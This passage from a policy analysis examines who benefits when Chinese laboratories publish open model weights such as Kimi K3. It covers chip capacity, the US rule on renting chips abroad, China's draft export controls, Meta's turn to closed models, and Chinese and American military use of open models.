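However, the argument ignores what each country would run without the release. American companies already have models about as good as K3, though more expensive, while Chinese companies cannot officially buy Claude. Suppose K3 makes each American chip 2% more useful and each Chinese chip 15% more useful. If the United States has five times as many chips, its gain equals 10% of China's capacity, while China's gain equals 15%. The United States would benefit more only if its lead in chips exceeded China's lead in gain per chip. Nobody has measured the gain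 per chip in either country, so the argument shows only that the United States could benefit more.

#### The Takshashila reply

Kotasthane and colleagues deny that China is short of computing power for serving models. They point to reports of unused capacity at Chinese cloud companies and argue that older Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910B are good enough for ordinary use. They say DeepSeek stopped accepting new registrations in January 2025 because it had planned poorly for a sudden rush of users.

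They mainly dispute the theory that Chinese laboratories publish weights because they cannot serve everyone themselves, arguing that the companies with the fewest chips would then publish the most. But Alibaba has the most chips and releases the most models of any Chinese company, and Meta published its Llama models despite having one of the largest chip fleets in the world.

This is good evidence against the theory about motives, but it doesn't establish how many chips China has. The reports of unused capacity are more relevant, though some of that capacity may be no use for a model like K3, which needs dozens of older chips with very fast connections between them. Moonshot also ran out of capacity in July 2026, although Kotasthane and colleagues could say that it made the same planning mistake as DeepSeek. They accept that Chinese companies struggle to match the size of American chip fleets.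 China may therefore have enough chips for most of its current customers and still have far fewer than the United States. In that case, American hosts could do more with a released model, but few Chinese users would lack access to it.

### Tuning a model for Nvidia or Huawei chips

The same chips can run the same model at very different speeds. When LMSYS first got K3 working on Nvidia chips, a single user received 44 tokens per second, and a series of improvements raised this to 112. About 10 of the 68 extra tokens per second came from kernels that Nvidia wrote or helped to write. A kernel is a small program that carries out one step of the computation on a particular kind of chip. Another 28 came from faster communication between chips, partly through features of Nvidia's network hardware.

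LMSYS then added a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead so that K3 can check them all at once, and the speed reached 423 tokens per second. Some of its other work increased the number of users the system could serve. At first, eight GB300s slowed down badly with 16 coding-agent sessions. They could handle 48 only after LMSYS divided the record of each conversation among the chips instead of keeping a full copy on every one. Unlike the kernels, that change would in principle help on any company's chips.

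On release day, the best public support for K3, a leading Chinese model, was for American chips. LMSYS had worked with Moonshot and Nvidia before the release, and vLLM had previewed its own support a week earlier, so customers with Nvidia chips had a well-tuned version from the first day. vLLM also supported AMD's MI355X at launch. Running K3 on Huawei chips requires a separate, converted copy of the weights. The example in vLLM's Huawei guide handles up to 133,120 tokens at a time, about an eighth of K3's full context, though the guide describes this setup as a starting point, not the best the chips can do.

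Some of the work also benefits Moonshot. Moonshot published fast code for K3's new type of attention, Shikhar Mishra, an outside programmer, made it faster on the H100, and the vLLM project tested and adopted the improvements within a day. Moonshot can use the result on its own Nvidia chips. Huawei's engineers can borrow the ideas but have to write their own code.

A creator can influence all this through the number format and layer shapes it chooses. Moonshot writes in its model card that it chose K3's formats for "broad hardware compatibility". A Chinese laboratory could instead design a model around Huawei's chips and prepare the software for them first. American hosts could still run the model, but they would have to do the tuning themselves, which would lengthen their effective-use delay.

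### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300 chips in Thailand, probably to train its models.

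In mid-November, BIS released a rule restricting China's remote access to AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called their role unheard of. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

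The rule covers sales and transfers of advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. That is about 760 H200s, 330 B200s or 200 B300s, based on Nvidia's published speeds. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a host buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese ones.

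A host that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Separately, sellers now need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer is an American company that meets certain conditions.

#### What Chinese laboratories can still do

A Chinese laboratory can still rent a useful number of chips below the threshold. Any of the three sets of Nvidia chips above would have enough memory for a full retraining of K3, and Harvey's project, with about 150 B300s, would also fit. But some training would take too long. Training K3 on another 15 trillion tokens, the amount Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5, would take about a year. It would require 6 × 104 billion × 15 trillion, or about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At 16 bits per number, 12 million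 units come to 750,000 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that, a reasonable guess, it would run at 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Serving a model is easier to keep below the threshold. The same 330 B200s could hold 20 copies of K3, and the copies do not need to communicate, so a laboratory could rent chips in several unconnected data centres. However, the threshold seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so a popular data centre could reach it quickly. Small experiments can also be spread across data centres, but a large training run is harder to split because its chips must exchange data constantly. The rule will therefore probably do most to slow the pretraining of new models and the heaviest retraining of existing ones. Its effect also depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants and how many H200s Chinese laboratories can buy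 for use at home.

The rule restricts which customers a data centre can serve, whatever model it runs. According to the law firm's description, a Singaporean company that offers K3 to its own customers is not providing computing power to a Chinese company, though it might be if it ran K3 on Moonshot's behalf. This gives Chinese laboratories another reason to publish weights, because foreign hosts can run a published model on chips that its creator can no longer freely rent.

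The same rule also formally removed an export control on the weights of certain models. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control.

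## The creator's head start, the returns from adoption and control of the next release

Even if a rival has the chips and know-how to retrain a released model as well as its creator can, the creator still had the model first. The creator may also gain money, users and ideas from everyone who adopts the model, and it decides whether to release another.

### How long the creator has the model to itself

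A creator can use a model from the day training finishes. Outsiders rarely learn that date, but OpenAI disclosed that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before launching it. Many creators also sell access to a model before they publish its weights, which adds a second delay. TensorFeed reported that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai) offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers from 13 June 2026 and planned to publish the weights the following week. Other creators have waited longer.

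| Model | First available | Weights published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year |
| DeepSeek R1 | November 2024 (preview) | January 2025 | Two months |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | About ten days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Early November 2026 | A few weeks at most |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was already selling Grok 4 when it published Grok 2, so it gave up almost nothing. Moonshot gave up much more by releasing K3, its best model. It was the only seller of K3 for ten days, but it ran out of capacity after three, so it benefited less than it might have.

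A delay of ten days is short compared with the time an outsider needs to do anything ambitious with the weights. Cursor took about seven weeks to turn K2.5 into Composer 2, and Moonshot published K2.6 a month later. Cursor's work had taken up about 60% of the time between the two Moonshot releases. Moonshot then released K2.7-Code 53 days after K2.6, and K3's weights 45 days after that. An outsider that needs seven weeks for each model could never keep up with releases this frequent if it had to start again from each one.

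Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the old K2.5 checkpoint, although K2.6 was already out when Composer 2.5 launched. Composer 2.5 still matched K2.6 in coding. The creator's head start therefore matters less to an outsider whose own training improves the model more than the creator's next release does. It matters most to those who want the best general model and plan to change it only slightly.

How much the head start matters also depends on who the rival is. Anthropic and OpenAI already had slightly stronger models than K3 when Moonshot unveiled it, so they lost nothing by getting the file ten days late. Universities and small software companies were waiting for the file, but a short wait seldom matters much to them either. A ten-day head start could be decisive only if someone could use the model to do lasting harm or gain a lasting advantage within days, as with a model that finds flaws in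 other people's software.

#### Versions that stay in the laboratory

Developers sometimes withhold the models they used to train the ones they release. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which has nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 and used it as a teacher for the two smaller Llama 4 models it released, but it never released Behemoth itself. Moonshot also did not release the nine specialist models from which it distilled K3. A distilled model usually performs slightly worse than its teachers, so Moonshot may have had models that were better at mathematics or programming than K3.

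Chinese companies have also kept some flagship models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max, launched in September 2025, on its own servers and published smaller Qwen models. A year later, it had released an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than two trillion parameters, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, also above that size, is closed. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages.

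The best model outsiders can get is sometimes the creator's best and sometimes its second best, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Who uses whose models

Most figures on the adoption of open-weight models come from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models made by individuals, online communities and developers elsewhere. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models that the researcher Nathan Lambert started in August 2025, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads that summer.

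Hugging Face counts a download each time a computer requests certain model files. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour can add thousands of downloads a year without adding a user, while a cloud company may download K3 once and serve it to a million people. Small models dominate the totals because they fit on ordinary machines, so a lead in downloads is weak evidence of who uses the strongest models. The figures also leave out ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, which many Chinese developers use.

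Another measure is the number of derivatives, which are models that people have made from existing ones and uploaded. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), put the Chinese share of new derivatives on Hugging Face at 63% in September 2025. This measure comes closer to showing who builds on what, but uploaders state the parent model themselves, and many derivatives are compressed copies of the original. The count also misses versions that companies keep private, such as Cursor's Composer, which is probably the most successful product anyone has made from a Kimi model.

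#### Tokens and spending

OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models, counts the tokens each model processes, which measures actual use rather than interest. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed 100 trillion of these tokens and found that Chinese open models averaged about 13% of weekly traffic over a year, rising from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026, processing 4.12 trillion tokens in the week of 9 February compared with 2.94 trillion for American models, according to counts based on OpenRouter's public rankings.

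OpenRouter's customers, however, are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, which makes them more sensitive to price than a bank or a hospital would be. The figures exclude companies that contract directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, or that run K3 on their own machines. A few weeks of free access to a new model can also greatly raise its share. Coding agents, which reread long files at every step, use far more tokens than people asking questions, so a model popular for coding will look more popular than it is.

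Spending data differ sharply. Ramp, an American corporate card company, publishes an index of how many of its customers pay for AI. Nearly all of these payments go to American suppliers and very few to Chinese ones. But if a company rents K3 from an American cloud provider, Ramp records only a payment to that provider. The index also counts each paying business equally, regardless of how much AI it uses.

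The token and spending data can both be accurate. Chinese models can process a large share of developers' tokens while Chinese companies receive almost none of American businesses' spending, because the models are cheap and other companies host many of them. None of the measures covers use on private machines very well, and a government or military that had downloaded a model would want to keep its use hidden.

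### What comes back to the creator

In *Two Loops*, Luong argues that open models help China through two self-reinforcing cycles. In one, developers worldwide adopt Chinese models, improve them and build tools for them, which makes the next models better and more widely used. In the other, Chinese companies put AI into factories, warehouses and robots, and the data they collect there improves both the AI and the industries that use it. If Luong is right, Chinese laboratories gain from foreign users even when those users pay nothing.

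The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* similarly argues that, in the first cycle, China offsets some of the effect of American chip controls by releasing its models and letting developers elsewhere improve them. It does this because it cannot accumulate hardware as the United States does.

#### Improvements and data

The evidence that foreign developers improve Chinese models is mixed. Moonshot can use the faster attention code that outside programmers wrote for K3, and it can read Cursor's long technical report on how to retrain a Kimi model. But Cursor has not published Composer's weights or training data. K3's licence does not require anyone who improves the model to share the result, so a company with a valuable improvement has good reason to keep it private.

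Users' data mostly goes to whoever runs the model. If an American programmer uses K3 through an American host, the host sees which answers the programmer accepts or rejects, but Moonshot doesn't. Cursor used this kind of information to improve Composer. So Moonshot learns from the customers of its own service but much less from the far larger number of people its open release may reach.

Luong's second cycle seems stronger, since a Chinese factory's data can stay with the factory and its Chinese suppliers. But the cycle does not depend on foreigners having the weights. A Chinese laboratory could supply every factory in Guangdong with a model that nobody outside China could download. Open release helps thousands of small companies adopt a model without negotiating, but most of the benefit comes from using AI in industry and would remain if China released less abroad.

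#### Revenue

Foreign hosts paid Moonshot nothing for most uses of K2. The stricter K3 licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot before they resell the model, but the company has not published what these agreements cost. If a customer spends $1 million a year on K3 through an American host and the host passes on a hypothetical 10%, Moonshot gets $100,000. If the customer bought the service directly from Moonshot, Moonshot would keep the whole payment but would need the chips to serve that customer. When it has no spare chips, even a small fee from the host is more than it would otherwise have earned.

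Chinese laboratories still earn little relative to how much people use their models. The Chinese financial news service Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reported in October that the overseas revenue of Chinese models was not keeping up with the growth in their use. Meinhardt and her co-authors also found it uncertain whether the ways of earning money from open weights would last.

An open release may benefit its creator in other ways. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups saw from the attention DeepSeek received how openness can help them attract investors and staff. Developers who use Qwen may also buy more from Alibaba's cloud business. Moonshot and DeepSeek, by contrast, mostly sell access to the same models they give away, so other companies that host those models compete with them directly.

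#### Chips and standards

Open models might also help China sell chips. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. If popular models ran just as well on Huawei's chips, customers would have less reason to stay with Nvidia. The Jamestown Foundation quotes a claim that Chinese chips are "rapidly dismantling" this advantage.

K3 is poor evidence for that claim, because the best public software for it on release day was for American chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a July visit to China's main AI conference, also casts doubt on it. Practitioners there described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading international ones, and China's most advanced models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware for training. For now, a popular Chinese model probably adds more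 to Nvidia's chip sales outside China than to Huawei's.

Influence over standards is harder to measure. DeepSeek's GRPO became a standard training method in American laboratories, which made DeepSeek famous but brought it no royalties. Such influence can still be useful if it means outside engineers already know how to work with the creator's next model. A different company can also hold this influence. Many Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, offer their models through an interface that follows OpenAI's format, because so much existing software uses it. A customer can then switch between GPT and Kimi by changing a few lines of code.

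### China's Announcement No. 48

A creator cannot recall a released file, but it can refuse to publish the next one, and its government can block the release. China took a step towards controlling releases on 16 October 2026, when its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Companies may not export some technologies in the catalogue and need a licence to export the others. Of the proposed additions, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

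#### Which models the draft covers

Rong sets out the draft's thresholds for large models. A licence would be necessary for the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it qualifies by size, but it probably falls well short of the computing threshold. It has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have had to pretrain it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations (10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion)), over five times as many as it used for K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten, according to Rong. The ranking condition is the most flexible of the three, because it can cover a small, efficient model and a model can drop out of the top ten when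 others overtake it.

A model of any size can also fall under the rules because of its training data. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that China would ban exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two legal categories for data that bears on national security. Similarly, a company would need a licence to export an agent above certain performance levels, such as the ability to coordinate 60 agents at once, and could not export it at all if its main use was in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

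#### What happens to open releases

Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. This exemption covers the published weights of K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but presumably not what their creators kept back, such as unpublished checkpoints and training methods. An American company could therefore keep using K3, but Moonshot might need a licence to sell that company the unpublished methods behind the model.

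China's Ministry of Commerce plans automatic licences for new open releases. Its spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that companies could basically export as soon as they had reported the export.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already in the public domain | Exempt |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
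| Access through an API, app or website | Not an export of technology |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of technology |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
| Other deployment on servers abroad | Licence required |

The draft is most lenient toward services that run in China and full public releases, and strictest toward private arrangements in which a Chinese company installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers. A government could reasonably choose such a system if it wants Chinese models to spread and wants to know who is getting its unpublished technology. One might expect a government worried about rivals to do the reverse, since a public release reaches every rival rather than a single customer.

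Even if a licence is automatic, requiring companies to report every major open release means officials can later begin to refuse some without designing a new system. Webster argues that the Chinese government could already stop a release by legal or other means. If so, the draft makes it easier for Beijing to use a power it already had.

#### What already applies

The list of technologies is a draft. The ministries took comments on it until 15 November, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. But since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce first, and this will continue until the revised catalogue takes effect. The requirement also applies to exports already under way on 16 October.

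Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. They have to name the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price. The third case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to a takeover by Meta. According to Rong, China in April 2026 ordered the parties to cancel the deal, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The government could not take back what Manus's engineers already knew, but it stopped an American company from buying the team.

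On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensed technology for use overseas. The announcement requires companies only to register and doesn't mention a decision by officials, but some English coverage treated registration as permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, used the word "clear", and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called it an approval. The registrations show that two leading laboratories complied and kept publishing, but not how the ministry would handle a release it disliked.

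Chinese laboratories have continued to publish important work. DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its internal software for running models, on 20 October, according to 第一财经. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November. That model is well above the draft's size threshold, so the new policy has not so far prevented all releases of the kind it covers.

#### Why Beijing might close the tap

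The announcement followed months of discussion. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report of 21 July that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers abroad. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described options ranging from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China. That same month, leaders of Chinese laboratories told visitors from Asia Society that they faced no pressure to close their models. Both accounts could be true, because officials can consider a restriction without pressing companies to act before they decide.

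The October draft is much milder than the strictest of these options. Webster attributes Beijing's tolerance to the benefits of open release and the limited dangers officials have seen so far. He doubts that officials worry about dissidents using open models, because the government already watches communication inside China closely. He thinks a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks on Chinese targets is more likely to change officials' minds. An American and British government assessment in July rated the leading Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities as significantly behind. If Webster is right, Chinese releases could become less open as the models improve, whatever the state of relations with the United States.

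Yuyuan Tantian contrasts China's approach with that of the United States, which it says restricts technology based on the country receiving it. The Biden administration's control on model weights, which the Commerce Department removed in November, used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also exempted published weights. China doesn't treat all countries alike either, since the ministry's spokesperson promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. An open-weight model would be available to every country, but Beijing could let a laboratory license unpublished weights to members alone.

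### Meta's turn towards closed models

Meta has gone much further towards closing its models, and without any order from its government. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give its models away because, unlike OpenAI, it did not make its money selling access to them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI, because Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone. He argued that if Llama became the standard, outside developers would make it cheaper and better, and Meta would benefit along with everyone else.

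A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 the company launched a closed model, Muse Spark, the first from its new superintelligence laboratory, and said it hoped to open future versions. Meta nevertheless signed the open letter defending open weights that July.

Meta's reasons for openness depended on its circumstances. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, when Chinese laboratories were already offering free models that were at least as good, so Meta was getting less influence for its money. Meta had also begun to spend far more on researchers and data centres, and a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on a technology has a stronger reason to sell it. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone and need the attention, and these reasons would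 also weaken if they grew rich or could buy enough chips.

The change did little harm to the Chinese developers who had once relied on Llama, because they already had Qwen and DeepSeek models to start from. Meta would have set them back further if it had stopped publishing in the summer of 2023, when Llama had few rivals. A supplier that stops releasing models has very little power over its former users once good substitutes exist.

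### If the next release does not come

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their models tomorrow, an American company that had built its product on K3 would still have K3, and its product would work as well as before. The company could keep the model up to date by training it on recent text and code, but it would lose the free improvement it had expected from the next Kimi model.

How much that matters depends on what else is available. If Moonshot had kept K3 to itself in July, people who needed open weights would have had to use GLM-5.2, which scores about six points lower on Artificial Analysis's index. Customers who only wanted a good model could have paid for a slightly stronger closed one. If they lost access to new Chinese models, most American companies would therefore still have capable AI, but they would pay more or have less control over their data. Chinese users of American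 open models, however, cannot officially buy the closed American models instead.

American open-weight models would probably fill part of the gap. Thinking Machines came close to K3 in coding within four months of K3's release, although its first model was trained with a little help from K2.5. If every Chinese laboratory closed its models at once, American developers would lose models that help them train their own, as well as models they use directly, and progress in open models might slow for a time. But American laboratories would have more reason to release their own models, because they would face less competition from free ones.

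Switching would still take work, because Harvey could not move the adapter it trained for K3 to a model with different layers and would have to train a new one. But it could reuse its legal tasks and grading criteria, which probably took more thought than the training run. Gradient Flow advises companies to stop assuming they will be able to download every future Chinese model. That advice is fairly easy to follow for a company that keeps its own tasks, tests and data, since it can try several open-weight models now and retrain the best one when it has to switch.

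## Whether a military can use a rival's weights

A software company that loses its supply of Chinese models can switch to another supplier. Armed forces have further problems with a rival country's model, because a law or licence may forbid them to use it and they may not trust it. The claim that open releases favour nobody assumes that neither problem exists. The best-known relevant case is from 2024, when Chinese military researchers built on an American model.

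### ChatBIT

Six researchers from three Chinese institutions built a model called ChatBIT from the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Reuters reported the work in November 2024, and the Ghanaian Times reprinted the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions. Llama was a common choice for Chinese developers at the time.

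*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that the researchers claimed ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model made from Llama, on two measures, BLEU and ROUGE. These count the words and phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues picks up their vocabulary, so it would probably score higher even if its reasoning were no better. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

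Reuters wrote that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. That figure is the Vicuna team's own estimate of Vicuna's quality in general conversation, so it doesn't mean that ChatBIT came close to GPT-4. The researchers did not say how they defined performance or whether the model had been put into service, and Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that most models train on. She was comparing fine-tuning with pretraining, which always uses far more data. Vicuna's makers had fine-tuned it on only about 70,000 conversations. ChatBIT's data was probably enough to change how Llama responded on military subjects, but not enough to make it much more capable.

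Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited use of the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce its policy once the files were public. The policy made no exception for American forces, but in the same month as the Reuters story, Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, announced that Meta was making Llama available to American agencies and contractors working on national security. After that, the PLA still had the same files as the American military, but not Meta's permission to use them.

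Other Chinese defence researchers experimented with Llama. Cheung describes work at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat, while a separate program made the rapid adjustments. Together, they raised the simulation's reward score by about 25 to 31%. Researchers also complained that Llama lacked military knowledge and had been trained on too little Chinese text. Although they had the same file as everyone else, they had to supply much of what made it useful to them.

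### The models the Chinese military asks for now

Chinese military buyers now mostly ask for Chinese models. The best evidence is the PLA's published procurement notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) draw on thousands of AI-related notices from three years. Two US House committees published more examples in November, which IANS summarises in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

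| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | Use and local adaptation on an office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | Cyber training range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
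| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and agents on an isolated network | IANS |

These models all have Chinese names, but one may be partly American. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 may have meant DeepSeek's best-known model of that size, which is one of the Llama models DeepSeek retrained on R1's outputs. If so, the laboratory was asking for a modified version of Meta's weights.

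The PLA clearly favoured DeepSeek in 2025. A Reuters review carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen. The May 2026 request named four model families, so the military may no longer favour one supplier as strongly.

These notices show what the military wanted to buy, which is not always what it uses. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Some notices may belong to the same project. The cyber range in the March 2025 notice was meant to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", and the House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July. The committees identified no live operation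 in which the military had used DeepSeek.

Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyses security threats, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025 and was probably using them for intelligence work. Cheung and Lau report that some research institutes had already begun pilots and that private companies had won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools.

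Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the timing is right, the speed helps a commander only if the system's assessments are about as good as the planners'.

#### Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese military researchers still use American models to train Chinese ones. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation reviewed more than 80 papers and patents in 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a Chinese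 model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks.

The unit was willing to learn from an American model but not to rely on one for secret work. Part of its objection must have been that using GPT-3.5 means sending data to OpenAI. An open-weight model avoids that problem because it can run on a machine with no outside connection.

Not all of the 80 documents show that the work relied on American AI. Distillation is also an ordinary way to shrink a model. In one of the papers, the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used it to fit an image-processing model onto drones that may lose contact with their operators. Reuters does not say that the larger model was American.

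### What American law forbids

American law limits the armed forces' use of Chinese models. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from certain developers. Summaries often overstate the section's scope. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says that it prohibits AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it in much the same way.

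The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, has a strict rule for one group of companies and a weaker one for everyone else. The strict rule covers DeepSeek, the investment firm behind it, High Flyer, and any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least a 20% stake in. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to order these companies' AI removed from the Pentagon's systems.

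For other developers, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance to remove AI that he judged a risk to national security. This weaker rule applies to any AI company that is based in one of the four countries, is under the unmitigated ownership, control or influence of one of them, or appears on one of two government lists.

| Who developed the AI | Pentagon systems | Contractors, in their work for the Pentagon |
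|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, High Flyer or its affiliates | Must remove it | May not use it |
| Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese companies | Must remove it if the Secretary issues guidance | May not use it if the Secretary issues guidance |
| An American company that retrained a Chinese model | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

Section 1532 bars a company from using DeepSeek to perform a Pentagon contract, but not from using it for other customers. The Secretary can also waive the prohibitions case by case for scientific research, for testing and training, for counterterrorism and other military operations, and for "mission critical functions", so the Pentagon can still study DeepSeek's models under a waiver. When he grants one, he must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk.

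In November 2026, the House committees' chairmen were still urging Washington to extend federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek, so a general ban on Chinese models was probably not yet in place.

#### American models made from Chinese weights

Suppose an American company retrains a DeepSeek model and sells it to a defence contractor under a new name. Section 1532 covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by" DeepSeek. One can argue that the ban doesn't apply because the American company developed the new product, or that it does apply because anyone who uses the product still uses the AI that DeepSeek developed. The section doesn't define "successor" or mention models that others retrain.

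Freshfields, a law firm, compares the new restrictions in section 1532 with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which targeted Huawei's telecommunications equipment. Section 889 expressly covers systems that use the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component. Section 1532 has no such wording, which favours the narrower reading, though a cautious contractor would probably avoid the product anyway.

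Cursor's Composer 2.5 is an easier case for now because its starting model, K2.5, came from Moonshot, which the strict rule does not cover. If the Secretary issued guidance against Moonshot, lawyers would have to decide who "developed" Composer, since Cursor supplied most of the computing power but none of the starting weights. American models that learned from a Chinese model's outputs without starting from its weights, as Inkling did with K2.5, would fit the ban's wording less closely.

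A buyer also has to know which model a product is built on. The joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Cursor, for example, did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. The chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model.

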